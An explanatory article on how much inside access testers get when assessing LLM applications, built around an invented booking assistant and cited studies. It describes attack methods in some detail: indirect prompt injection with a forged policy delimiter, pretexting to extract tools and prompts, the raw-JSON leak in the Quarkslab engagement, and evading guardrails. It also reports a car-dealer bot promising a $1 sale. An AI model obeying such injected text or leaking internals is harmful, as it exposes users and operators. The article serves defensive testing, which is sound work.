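# Black-box, grey-box and white-box access in security assessments of LLM applications

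## The parts of an LLM application and the three levels of access

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces text in reply. An LLM application is a product in which ordinary software sends text to an LLM and uses the output, for example to answer a customer or move money. In a security assessment, a company has testers attack its application and report the weaknesses they find. Practitioners also call this red teaming when the testers work as a real attacker would.

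Before testing starts, the company decides what the testers may see. It can give them only the running product, or also the instructions it wrote for the model, the code around the model, the logs and the results of its own earlier tests. The testers' access level is how much inside information they get and how much of the system's internals they can reach. Security testers describe it as black box, grey box or white box, labels that are older than language models and fit them imperfectly.

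### One request, step by step

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant on its website. A customer signs in, writes that the airline has cancelled Friday's flight, and asks for a refund.

Her message goes first to the orchestration code, the software that assembles the model's input, calls the model, runs the model's tool calls and handles its output. This code first passes the message through a guardrail, a filter or classifier outside the model that blocks or changes inputs, outputs or tool calls. A guardrail can be a simple list of forbidden phrases. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) also lists separate language models that screen the input, and databases that help recognise attack prompts.

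The next part is retrieval, in which the software searches a document index for passages and adds them to the model's input. The travel company has split its refund rules, baggage rules and visa notes into short passages and stored each one with an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The software also converts the customer's question into an embedding and selects the few passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

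The orchestration code now puts the input together. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which it places before the user's text each time it calls the model. Here the developer tells the model to be polite, to grant refunds only under the cancellation policy and never to discuss other people's bookings. Next, the code adds three tool schemas. A tool schema gives the model the name, purpose and parameters of a function it may call. The booking assistant has schemas for looking up a booking, issuing a refund and sending an email. The code then adds the retrieved passages and the customer's message.

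The model therefore works from one long text that combines writing from the company, the customer, and whoever wrote the documents. Markers usually separate the pieces, but nothing forces the model to treat the pieces differently. This makes prompt injection possible, where text from a user or a document makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the customer types the text herself, and indirect if the text is in material that the software fetches. For example, if a partner hotel can edit a page that feeds the policy index, it could add a sentence telling the assistant to refund every booking at the hotel.

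The travel company rents its model, so the application sends the assembled text over the network to a vendor, which returns the model's reply. That reply may be an answer for the customer or a request for a tool. The model doesn't run tools itself; code called a tool handler carries out each request. For a request to look up a booking, the handler queries the company's database. The orchestration code then adds the result to the input and calls the model again. One line from the customer leads to four model calls: three to request the flight lookup, refund and confirmation email, and one to write the closing message.

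The company can write the refund limit into the system prompt as a sentence, or into the refund handler as a check that rejects any larger sum. According to OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit software-security foundation, controls that exist only in a system prompt do not hold against injection. A customer who asks the assistant for a larger refund and is refused cannot tell whether the limit is in the prompt or the handler.

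The answer passes through a second guardrail before it appears in the browser. While handling the request, the software writes a trace, a step-by-step record of that request that includes the assembled input, retrieved passages, tool calls, guardrail decisions and answer. The company also keeps an evaluation record of its past test cases, results and known failures, and customers see neither this record nor the trace.

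Published research covers these parts unevenly. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on systems that act through tools. About 66 per cent of the papers dealt with the model's inputs, including prompt injection, and only 4.7 per cent with the system's actions, including tool misuse and code injection. A tester who works mainly from published attacks will test the chat window thoroughly but the refund handler, which moves money, only lightly.

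The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that a well-tested, secure model from an outside vendor does not guarantee that the whole system is secure, and it advises testing the system as a whole. For the same reason, OWASP recommends that testers send their attacks to the application's own interface rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters.

### Black, grey and white box

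The three labels come from software testing and from penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a computer system. NCC Group, a security-testing firm, describes white-box testing as informed, meaning that the client gives the attack team information the public lacks, and black-box testing as uninformed. In *Gray Box vs White Box vs Black Box*, the firm Secure Ideas says that testers start a black-box test of a company's external network with only the company's name.

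The boundaries between the levels are loose. The US standards agency NIST defines white-box testing in its glossary entry *White Box Testing* as testing that assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the target's internal structure and implementation. Its entry for grey-box testing, under the heading *focused testing*, assumes "some knowledge" of them. Neither entry gives a threshold between "some" and "substantial". Other definitions of white-box testing are stricter. Jisc's *Penetration testing*, advice for UK colleges and universities that buy such tests, describes it as testing in which the client provides full information.

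In a black-box assessment of an LLM application, testers use the product as an outsider or ordinary user would, and the client tells them nothing about how it works internally. For the booking assistant, they get the website and perhaps a customer account. In a grey-box assessment, they get some internal information, such as the system prompt, tool schemas or logs, but not all the code. In a white-box assessment, they get the application's code, prompts, configuration and logs. They rarely get the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour, because the travel company does not have them.

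"Grey box" is the least informative of the three labels. One team might receive only the system prompt, another the tool schemas and a month of traces, and both would call their work grey box. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds to the ambiguity by treating grey box as a special case of white box in most of its guide. Under that convention, a "white-box" report on the booking assistant could come from testers who never read the refund handler's code.

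### Other meanings of the same words

Research on models uses these labels differently. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 272 studies on prompt attacks and defences, defines them by how much of the model is exposed to the attacker. Black-box access is limited to input and output. Grey-box access adds limited signals such as log probabilities, the scores the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the model's parameters, architecture and gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, which lets an attacker search efficiently for strings that get past the model's refusals.

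By this definition, a tester who has read all of the booking assistant's code is still mounting a black-box attack, because the model runs on a vendor's servers. So the travel company can learn almost nothing about the value of opening its code to testers from a research paper's success rate for "white-box attacks". The same caution applies to published arguments for giving auditors deeper access to AI models, because much of that access is to weights and gradients.

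*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) uses the terms in a third way, in a proposed framework for companies that build on rented models. In the black-box stage, automated scanning tools probe the model's general behaviour without regard to the product. The grey-box stage adds the client's business context, including its users, internal rules and industry, while the model stays closed. The aim is to move from severity (how bad a behaviour is in general) to risk (how much harm it can do in this deployment).

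A tester who knows that refunds above €500 need a supervisor's approval will recognise an automatic refund of €600 as a breach, whereas an outsider would think the application was working correctly. Knowing this business rule is different from knowing how the refund handler works. Pinacho-Davidson includes orchestration and tools in what the grey-box stage examines, so the two senses of "grey-box" overlap, but a client could supply all the business context without giving access to the code.

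| Setting | Black box | Grey box | White box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | No inside information | Some knowledge of structure and implementation | Substantial or full knowledge |
| Research on models (Hong and colleagues) | The model's inputs and outputs | Limited signals, such as log probabilities | Parameters, architecture, gradients |
| Assessment of an LLM application | The product as a user meets it | Some of the prompts, tool schemas or logs | Code, prompts, configuration and logs, seldom weights |
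| Pinacho-Davidson's framework | General probing of the model | Business context, users and rules of the deployment | No such level |

### Account privileges and test environment

In ordinary penetration testing, the labels also cover whether testers have accounts. *Get to Know Penetration Testing*, a training unit from the software company Salesforce, gives architectural diagrams and login credentials as examples of grey-box knowledge, although diagrams show testers how the system works while credentials let them act in it. Secure Ideas likewise lists valid test accounts under grey-box testing of internal networks.

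In the booking assistant, a tester's permissions can vary independently of their knowledge of the system. A tester with a staff account may be able to refund any booking without having seen the system prompt, while a colleague who has read all the code may attack the site as an anonymous visitor. Confusing permissions with knowledge leads to bad findings. If the assistant refunds a stranger's booking at a customer's request, it has failed badly, but if a supervisor made the request, it may have worked as designed. Some important tests depend much more on accounts than on information. To learn whether one customer can reach another's data, testers need two ordinary customer accounts but no inside knowledge.

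Testers also have to choose an environment. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes the live system (production), a staging copy used for checks before release, and the development environment where engineers build the system. Attacks on the live system can slow it down for customers and set off alarms. If the product learns from its conversations, the attacks can also damage its later behaviour. Testing a copy avoids these problems, but the institute warns that the results may differ from those in production. OWASP asks testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product.

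Suppose the travel company's staging copy has its guardrail switched off, twelve sample policies in its index and a dummy payment service behind the refund tool. Testers who get all the code but work only on this copy have white-box knowledge of a system that customers do not use. The institute lets the choices of access and environment vary by scenario, so one assessment can include a black-box attack on the live system and a white-box attack in development, a combination that a single label for the whole assessment would hide.

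### Access set part by part

The three access labels are more useful when applied to each component of an LLM application, because the components have different owners. In the same guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises planners to work out whether black-box or white-box testing is feasible for each component before drawing up the overall plan. For a commercial model, black-box testing is practically the only option. The vendor may supply only limited logs, and its terms of use may cap the number of queries, which rules out tests that flood the service. If a company runs an open-source model on its own machines, testers can have access to the weights, gradients and confidence scores, and can also try to overload the model.

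The booking assistant, with some plausible suppliers filled in, shows how mixed the result can be.

| Part | Who holds it | Deepest access the travel company can give |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Model vendor | Black box: inputs, outputs and whatever settings the vendor exposes |
| System prompt, orchestration code, tool handlers | Travel company | White box |
| Guardrail classifier | A second vendor, with thresholds set by the travel company | Grey box: thresholds and logged decisions |
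| Policy index | The company's documents in a hosted database | Grey box: documents, search settings and permissions |
| Payment service behind the refund tool | Payment firm | Black box |

A client that rents its model can still offer white-box access to every part in this table except the model itself. The client owns those other parts, including the ones that decide who gets a refund.

The institute's guide is at version 1.10, from March 2025, which its web page, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024), still listed as the latest in August 2026. After that version, the institute updated a companion volume on what to evaluate, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), in response to the spread of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks with some independence. The red-teaming guide's worked example, in the annex *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025),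 comes from a trial on a system with retrieval. The part-by-part method also applies easily to tools, since a tool handler is another component with an owner.

### Four claims a finding can make

Access matters because testers need different evidence for different claims. They may want to show that a failure occurs in the booking assistant, why it occurs, how far it reaches, or that a whole class of failure is absent.

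Testers can most easily show that a failure occurs, for example by asking for a refund on a non-refundable ticket and receiving the money. One success is still weak evidence, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends deciding in advance what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attack, and OWASP wants findings to include the observed success rate. The institute also has planners choose one of three levels of confirmation: that an attack is possible, that evidence makes its success likely, or that it does succeed. Finding an outdated library with a known flaw confirms only that an attack is possible.

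The cause is harder to identify because one symptom can have several. The improper refund may come from a vague sentence in the system prompt, an outdated policy in the index, an instruction planted in a document, or a handler that never checks the fare type. Each needs a different fix. If the handler is the cause and the company rewrites the prompt instead, the problem will return when a customer words the request differently.

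Reach is the extent of the problem beyond the case the tester found. The flaw may affect one fare class or every booking in the database, and the email tool may share the faulty code. Someone may already have used the flaw, in which case the company needs to notify customers as well as fix the code.

Clients most want to hear that an application has no weaknesses, but failed attacks alone are poor evidence of that. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that the failure of every attack in an exercise does not guarantee that real attackers will fail too. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, then *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 100 that is about 0.05, so a hundred straight failures cannot exclude a success rate of nearly 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. An attacker with that success rate who tries fifty times has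 about a 78 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The calculation covers only the one attack that the testers repeated, not attacks they did not think of.

A claim that a vulnerability is absent can also rest on how the application works. If the refund handler takes the customer's identity from the signed-in session and ignores whatever name the model supplies, no wording in the chat window will make that handler refund a stranger's booking. Someone has to read the handler to know this, and must also establish that no other route leads to the payment service. The second task is a matter of coverage, meaning which parts of the application and which kinds of failure the tests reached.

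## What testers can learn from the outside

Testers with no inside information have to find an application's parts before they can attack them. The booking assistant's website shows a chat window but doesn't mention the policy index, three tools or two guardrails. Testers have to infer these from how the product behaves, and they probably won't test a part they have missed.

### From ordinary use to a tested guess

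PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, training material from a company that makes web-security tools, sets out a usual order of work. Testers first list the model's inputs, including material that reaches it indirectly, then work out what data and functions it can use before attacking. PortSwigger suggests asking the assistant which functions it can call. If that fails, testers can ask again under a pretext, for example by posing as its developer.

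A tester can learn a lot without any pretext by signing in to the booking assistant as a customer and making ordinary requests. If the assistant quotes the baggage rules word for word, it is probably retrieving documents. If it gives the current gate for Friday's flight, some tool must be reading live data. The browser's record of network traffic shows which addresses the page contacts and what comes back, sometimes including data that the page doesn't display. The tester can use these observations to guess how the assistant works, for example that it finds bookings through a function that takes a booking reference.

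If the function accepts any reference, a customer who enters a stranger's reference will see the stranger's booking. The tester can check this guess by entering a reference from a second test account. If the booking appears, the guess was right and the tester has a serious finding.

A refusal is harder to interpret because it could come from the prompt or the handler, but rewording the request can help tell them apart. If a reworded request produces the booking, the first refusal probably came from the model or a text filter, since a sound check in the handler would have rejected both requests. If every wording fails, the refusal could still come from either the prompt or the handler.

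Testers can also be wrong about where the model's output goes. Praetorian, a security firm, describes an assistant whose chat replies were limited to fixed templates. The model still filled in form fields, where an attacker could read its output, so a tester who checked only the chat window would have missed it.

Testers can sometimes learn more from the web server than from the model. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe a review of a large organisation's public AI assistant. They found the backend server's address in a script that the web page loads. They sent the server one malformed request, without logging in or crafting a prompt for the model, and got back a detailed error page meant for developers. The page listed every backend route and showed the administrator's password and the full system prompt. With the password, they could read every user's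 conversations and change the assistant's configuration.

### Identifying the model

Testers want to know which model an application uses because some attacks exploit weaknesses of a particular model. If they know the model, they can also rent access to it and rehearse their attacks. Asking the assistant which model it is can give a wrong answer. When Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 commercial models in *Just Ask*, 11 named a developer other than their own.

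Comparing behaviour is a better way to identify the model behind a service. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) set up 60 test services on six models. They extracted each service's prompt, gave it to all six models and chose the one whose answers most resembled the service's. This identified the right model 71.7 per cent of the time.

Other early methods sent every product the same fixed questions. A real product's guardrail may block those questions, and a medical assistant may decline one about code. A long system prompt can also change the answers so much that they no longer resemble the model's usual output. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) instead starts with harmless questions on the product's own subject. For the booking assistant, these might be about choosing between two fares. The method puts the same questions to each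 candidate model, and also has the candidates continue the product's answers and respond to follow-up questions. It then picks the candidate whose text is closest overall to the product's. With 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, it picked the right model 80.6 per cent of the time, 32.5 percentage points better than the baseline, and the right model was in its top five 92.1 per cent of the time.

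Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, told six models apart with 96 per cent accuracy by watching how each one made and repaired mistakes. Models break text into chunks called tokens, and model families differ in how they do this. Zhao and colleagues had each model copy an awkward string into a tool request, which some models garbled so that the software rejected it. The first error helped to separate families but could not distinguish a small model from a large one in the same family, whereas the sequence of attempted repairs could. Accuracy rose from 65.2 per cent with one string to 92.8 per cent with ten and 96 per cent with fifty.

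Zhao and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box because the auditor has no access to the model's weights or private prompts. But the auditor does see tool requests and error messages, which a customer using the booking assistant's chat window can't see. The method would normally need grey-box access to test that product.

Even a correct identification leaves most of the application unknown. Two travel companies can rent the same model and write very different refund handlers.

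### The Quarkslab engagement

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes in unusual detail a black-box red-team exercise that the security firm Quarkslab ran against a customer's support assistant in the pre-production environment. The testers soon had a clue about how the assistant was built, because its answers contained identifiers with a prefix assigned by LangChain, an open-source framework for building LLM applications. They never learned which model the customer used.

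The team made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 all asked the assistant, in some form, to reveal something about itself, and all of them failed. The testers hid these questions in legitimate requests, obscured the wording and gave the assistant roles to play. They also forged debugging output and tool results and tried known tricks for extracting system prompts.

Then they stopped asking about the assistant and specified only that it answer in raw JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, instead of prose. The first attempt at this also failed, but the next, attempt 131, returned something.

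By the end of the exercise, the same technique had exposed most of the assistant's structure. It revealed the router that assigns requests to specialised agents, the agents themselves, the tools and the arguments passed to them, the safety classifier's output, and internal procedures written for support staff. The testers then needed only a small script to collect the knowledge base subject by subject, but they never obtained the system prompt.

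According to El Yadini, the assistant's guardrail was an instruction in the system prompt that covered what users asked, and nothing checked what the assistant sent back. A customer who asks for an answer in JSON isn't asking about the assistant's internals, so the instruction did not stop the request, and the answer included the internals. El Yadini does not blame LangChain, and argues that only filtering the output will fix the problem permanently.

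The team used PyRIT, an open-source attack tool, to send series of prompts and longer conversations. The testers then replayed the promising ones by hand in fresh sessions until they could reproduce the result reliably.

For confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a mock-up, an assistant for an invented health insurer called MediFail Health. It has a router, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier and four fictional procedures, and it runs on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Its server returns the model's output to the user unchanged. The mock-up is simpler than the customer's system, and El Yadini uses it to show how the attack works, not how often it succeeds. The 129 failures and the leaks that followed happened in the real engagement, where Quarkslab had much less detail than this about the customer's system.

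### Genuine leaks and invented ones

When a tester asks a model for its system prompt, tool names or classifier scores, the model may return the real ones or make up something equally convincing. A black-box tester has no originals to compare the answers with.

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues proposed testing whether an extracted prompt is genuine by comparing it with other extractions. Copies of a real prompt should match, whereas a model that invents a prompt will probably invent a different one next time. To measure how well this works, they placed known prompts behind 11 models and sent up to 105 short requests for each prompt. They then trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate, from the other answers, how much of the true prompt a given answer contained. When its confidence was high, the extraction was genuine more than 90 per cent of the time on every model they examined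 except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on Claude 3, because Anthropic had published a version of its system prompt. Extractions made through several languages agreed with one another and were close to the published text, but all of them lacked the same three sentences and contained the same extra one. The researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt since publishing it, which would make the extracted version more current than the published one.

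The 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues also relies on agreement, but it shows how the test can mislead. Its automated agent chooses among 28 kinds of request and learns which ones work on each target. The study counts an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different approaches produce texts with similar meanings, scoring at least 0.7 on a similarity scale. The agent met this standard on all 41 models, but only xAI's Grok returned actual prompt text. For 68 per cent of the models, the agent recovered little beyond a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

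If an assistant gives the same generic text each time a tester asks for its system prompt, that agreement is weak evidence that the text is accurate. Most assistants will describe themselves as helpful and harmless every time, whatever their system prompt contains. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy, when the original prompt isn't public.

Where they did have the original prompts, the results were better but uneven. The extracted Grok prompt scored 0.89 for similarity to the one xAI had published, and the prompts extracted from two open-source coding assistants scored 0.87 and 0.67. The scores are based on embeddings, so they capture general meaning better than detail. Two versions of the booking assistant's prompt, one with a refund limit of €500 and one with €5,000, would score as almost identical, although the limit is the detail a tester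 most needs to get right.

Some applications may deliberately return false information. *Agent Harness Distillation* (2026) describes a defence in which an agent that detects an extraction attempt gives a false description of its structure. The description changes from one conversation to the next so that an attacker cannot combine the answers. A tester who repeats the request in a new conversation would notice the contradictions, but would not detect a defence that gave the same false description every time.

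Testers can therefore treat a leaked prompt as another guess to check. If the leaked text requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above €500, they can request €490 and then €510. A change in behaviour between the two requests is evidence that the text is accurate. The client can also tell testers whether the leaked text matches the real prompt, without handing over the prompt.

A failed extraction is also hard to interpret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 92.2 per cent of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction. Developers often respond by adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt, and researchers disagree about how much this helps. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), such an instruction greatly weakened every attack tested. Zheng and colleagues found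 that a simple instruction reduced the similarity of extracted prompts by only 6 per cent on average across four models, and a detailed description of known attacks reduced it by 18.4 per cent.

The attacks probably account for much of the difference. *Extracting System Prompt* used attacks that weren't designed to get past a defence, while Zheng and colleagues' agent changes its approach when an attack fails. A tester who fails to extract the booking assistant's prompt may have met a good defence or picked the wrong attack.

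### How many tries are enough

For an attack with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about an 87 per cent chance of showing up in 200 tries. Testers need 299 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

| Success rate per try | Chance of seeing it in 20 tries | In 50 tries | In 200 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
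|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 92% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 18% | 2,995 |

A tester who tries an attack twenty times by hand will usually catch it if it works one time in twenty, but will usually miss it if it works one time in a hundred.

When all *n* tries fail, the upper limit on the success rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n*. This comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p*, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 failures, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent.

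At that limit, an attacker who makes as many tries as the testers did has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out an attack that a persistent outsider could carry out, testers have to make many more attempts than they expect from the outsider.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. Twenty requests in one conversation are not, because the model's earlier refusals are part of the input for each new answer. Using a new session for each request removes that dependence. If the developer has set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, the tester may learn little more from 200 identical requests than from one.

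Testers must also recognise successful attacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and related evaluation tools. More than half of the evaluation tools offered an AI model to judge responses, and their documentation did not guarantee its reliability. If the judge detects only 80 per cent of successful attacks, an attack with a 1 per cent success rate appears to have a rate of 0.8 per cent, and testers need 373 tries instead of 299 for a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one success. After 200 apparent failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true success rate rises from 1.5 to about 1.9 per cent.

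The more serious limitation is that testers learn nothing about a different attack's success rate from the first attack's failures, unless they have some reason to think the two attacks work in the same way.

The Quarkslab engagement shows how badly the formula can mislead. Treating its first 129 failures as repetitions of a single attack would have put the upper limit at about 2.3 per cent, yet the second attempt to impose an output format succeeded. The 129 attempts varied widely in wording, but all rested on the assumption that the assistant had to be persuaded to talk about itself.

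Zhang and colleagues found something similar under controlled conditions. When they added a filter that blanked any answer sharing a run of five words with the secret prompt, the success rate of their original attack fell to zero on three models. They then had models disguise the text as they wrote it. On the largest model in this second experiment, they recovered approximate versions of 68 to 80 per cent of the prompts despite the filter. This matters for El Yadini's advice to filter the output, because a filter that looks for particular text can miss the same text in another form.

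CSET compares red teaming to testing a bank vault. A break-in proves there is a weakness, and a vault that stays shut is some evidence that the security works. But a test with lockpicks and rope covers only the building, so it doesn't show whether someone could talk an employee into opening the vault.

### Occurrence, reach and cause

A black-box test is much better at showing that a failure occurs. Testers with only a real customer's access can prove the failure by getting an improper refund paid into a customer's account. The assistant's reply alone is weaker evidence, because an assistant can announce a refund that no tool has issued. The testers therefore need to check the account, or a trace if the client will share one.

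Testers can show part of what a failure exposes. Quarkslab's script collected internal procedures one subject at a time, and the documents it returned established the minimum size of the leak. Testers can't determine the full size because they don't know how many documents exist. They also can't tell from the chat window whether someone else used the flaw before them.

The cause is usually the hardest thing to establish from the outside. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities in LLM systems, had to infer what happened inside from outputs and from consistency across trials, because its black-box tests could not observe intermediate steps or the decisions of safety components. It acknowledges that this limits its claims about causes. Sometimes the output is enough to identify the cause. The error page that Rehme and colleagues found, for example, could only have come from a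 server with debugging switched on.

A mock-up such as El Yadini's can narrow the possibilities by showing that a server which passes the model's output straight to the user is enough to produce this kind of leak. The customer's assistant may have had the same flaw, or its code may have added tool results to the reply at some other point, and the two could look alike from outside. The customer's engineers would have to read their own code to know where to fix it.

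## What the system prompt and guardrail settings reveal

A client can spare testers much of this guesswork by sharing the system prompt and the guardrail settings. Both already exist as text, and the client can provide them without giving access to its code. Testers can learn from the prompt how the client wants the assistant to behave, and from the settings what the software will block when the assistant behaves otherwise.

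### Reading the prompt rule by rule

Testers start by listing every rule in the prompt and noting what would enforce each one if the model ignored it. For the booking assistant, with an invented prompt, the list might begin like this.

| Instruction in the prompt | What could enforce it outside the model | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above €500 need a supervisor's approval | A check in the refund handler | Ask for €510 |
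| Never discuss other people's bookings | A handler that looks up only the signed-in customer's bookings | Ask for a booking made from a second test account |
| Treat anyone who quotes a code starting with STAFF as an employee | A check against the staff directory | Make up a code |
| Never promise compensation for a delay | A filter on the answer | Press for a promise in writing |

The prompt doesn't show whether the checks in the middle column exist, so testers have to ask the client's engineers, try the rule, or read the handlers. But without the prompt they would probably never have tested the third rule, because an outsider could chat with the assistant for weeks without typing a word that starts with STAFF. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from the security-training company SecureFlag, describes a similar flaw in a support assistant that routes customers by an internal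 tier code. An attacker who learns the code can pose as a high-tier customer.

OWASP advises testers to confirm that a control works under normal conditions before they attack it. If the assistant pays €510 to a customer who simply asks, the payment limit never worked, and testers learn nothing more about it by obtaining the same €510 through an elaborate attack.

No handler can enforce the fourth rule, because the assistant can break it with words alone. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* describes a 2023 case in which a car dealership's sales bot agreed to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and called the offer legally binding. For rules like this one, testers look for a check on the assistant's answers.

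Assessors also look for things that should not be in the prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, one of its ten main risks to LLM applications, mentions passwords, access keys and descriptions of user roles. Even the type of database behind a tool is useful to an attacker, who can then try SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) in the right dialect. A password in the prompt is a finding even if nobody extracts it, because the application sends the prompt to the model vendor with every request and may copy it into every trace.

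Finally, the system prompt helps testers write attacks that fit the application. Suppose the travel company's prompt tells the model that each retrieved passage will end with the line "End of policy extract". Testers can put that line in the middle of a partner hotel's page and follow it with a sentence written in the style of the company's instructions. The model may then mistake that sentence for a real instruction. Testers without the prompt would have to guess the line.

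### What guardrail settings add

The first setting to check is which text the guardrail scans. If it scans only the customer's message, the guardrail will miss an instruction hidden in a hotel's page. The assistant's replies can also go unchecked, as they did in the Quarkslab engagement.

Many guardrails score each text and block anything above a threshold. Suppose the booking assistant's filter scores from 0 to 1 and blocks above 0.8. An attack that scores 0.78 and one that scores 0.05 both get through and look the same in the chat window. Testers who can see the scores know that a slightly lower threshold would stop the first attack, but that no usable threshold would stop the second.

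Lowering the threshold can block more legitimate messages. If the assistant handles 10,000 messages a day and the new threshold wrongly blocks another 1 per cent of them, honest customers get 100 more refusals a day. OWASP therefore recommends testing harmless inputs alongside the attacks.

Some attacks look so ordinary that a filter can hardly catch them without blocking normal text too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give the example of a note claiming that a new company policy requires staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. They tested four filters with an automated attacker that saw the filter's score and verdict after every try. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent against the fourth, PIGuard. Ordinary customers never see such scores, so these figures apply to an attacker who has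 some inside access or a copy of the filter to practise on.

The order of the steps also matters. If the software screens a message and then translates it into English, the model receives text that the filter never checked. If the output filter runs only after the refund tool, it can block the assistant's message about an improper refund, but the refund has already been issued.

The last setting determines what happens when the filter crashes or takes too long. Some systems let the text through (failing open), and others block it (failing closed). If the filter fails open, an attacker may be able to get past it by slowing it down, perhaps with a very long message, whereas if it fails closed, the same message may stop the service for everyone. A tester on the outside sees only a slow reply, but one who knows the time limit can try to exceed it, or ask the client to stop the filter on a staging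 copy and see what gets through.

### Switching protections off one at a time

An attack may have failed because the model resisted it on its own, because an instruction in the system prompt helped the model resist it, or because a filter caught it. Testers can tell these causes apart by repeating the attack with one protection switched off.

The numbers in this example are invented. Testers plant an instruction in a hotel's page for the booking assistant to send customers to a false payment site. An input filter scans retrieved passages, the prompt includes a warning not to follow instructions found in documents, and an output filter checks replies for suspicious links. The testers make 200 attempts in each configuration and count how often the false link reaches the customer.

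| Configuration | False links in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 2 |
| Input filter off | 30 |
| Warning removed from the prompt | 4 |
| Output filter off | 4 |
| Both filters off | 64 |
| Both filters off and warning removed | 128 |

Without the input filter, the attack success rate rises from 1 to 15 per cent, roughly what an attacker would achieve after finding a wording that the filter misses. A client that saw only the first row would not know how much the low rate depended on one classifier.

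In the last two rows, where both filters are off, removing the warning doubles the number of false links from 64 to 128. The output filter stops about half of what reaches it, reducing the number from 64 to 30. Neither effect is clear in the third and fourth rows, because the input filter stops most attacks first and a difference between 2 and 4 in 200 could easily be chance. Testers therefore need some runs with several protections off, as well as the runs with one off.

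Tests with a filter switched off need the client's help. Switching off a filter on the live product would expose customers, so testers should use a staging copy that is otherwise identical. The client may be unable to switch off some protections, such as a filter that the model vendor runs on its own servers.

Researchers often do the opposite and add one defence at a time. *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplace, travel and banking tasks for assistants that use tools, tested four defences on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A detector for injected text raised so many false alarms that the assistant became much worse at its normal work. The simplest isolation method, in which the model chose the tools it needed before reading any outside text, did much better and cut attack success to 7.5 per cent. But in 17 per cent of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the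 attack. Because the experiment tested each defence alone, it did not measure how much they overlap.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini models without safety classifiers or other outside defences, the equivalent of the table's "both filters off" row. Sixteen AI agents shared notes and looked for a working injection in each of 100 scenarios. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted injection in 87 scenarios over 150 tries and in 66 over the full budget of up to 320.

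In a separate trial with the outside defences left on, attacks on an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That is far below the 99 per cent success rate against the same model without outside defences, but the trial also used different scenarios, a different attacking model and far fewer tries, so the filters' contribution can't be determined from the two results. A client with a staging copy can measure a filter's effect better by changing only the filter.

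### How much inside knowledge helps an attacker

An early measurement in *AgentDojo* suggested that knowing the system prompt barely helps attackers, which would mean testers could do without it. *AgentDojo* varied whether the injected text addressed the user and the model by their correct names, across 629 test cases on GPT-4o.

A neutral wording ("the model, the user") succeeded in 45.8 per cent of cases. Using both correct names raised this to 47.7 per cent, a gain of about 12 cases that could be chance. A wrong name cut it to about 23 per cent. In this experiment, an attacker who didn't know the names was much better off using neutral wording than guessing. But names are a very small part of a system prompt, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

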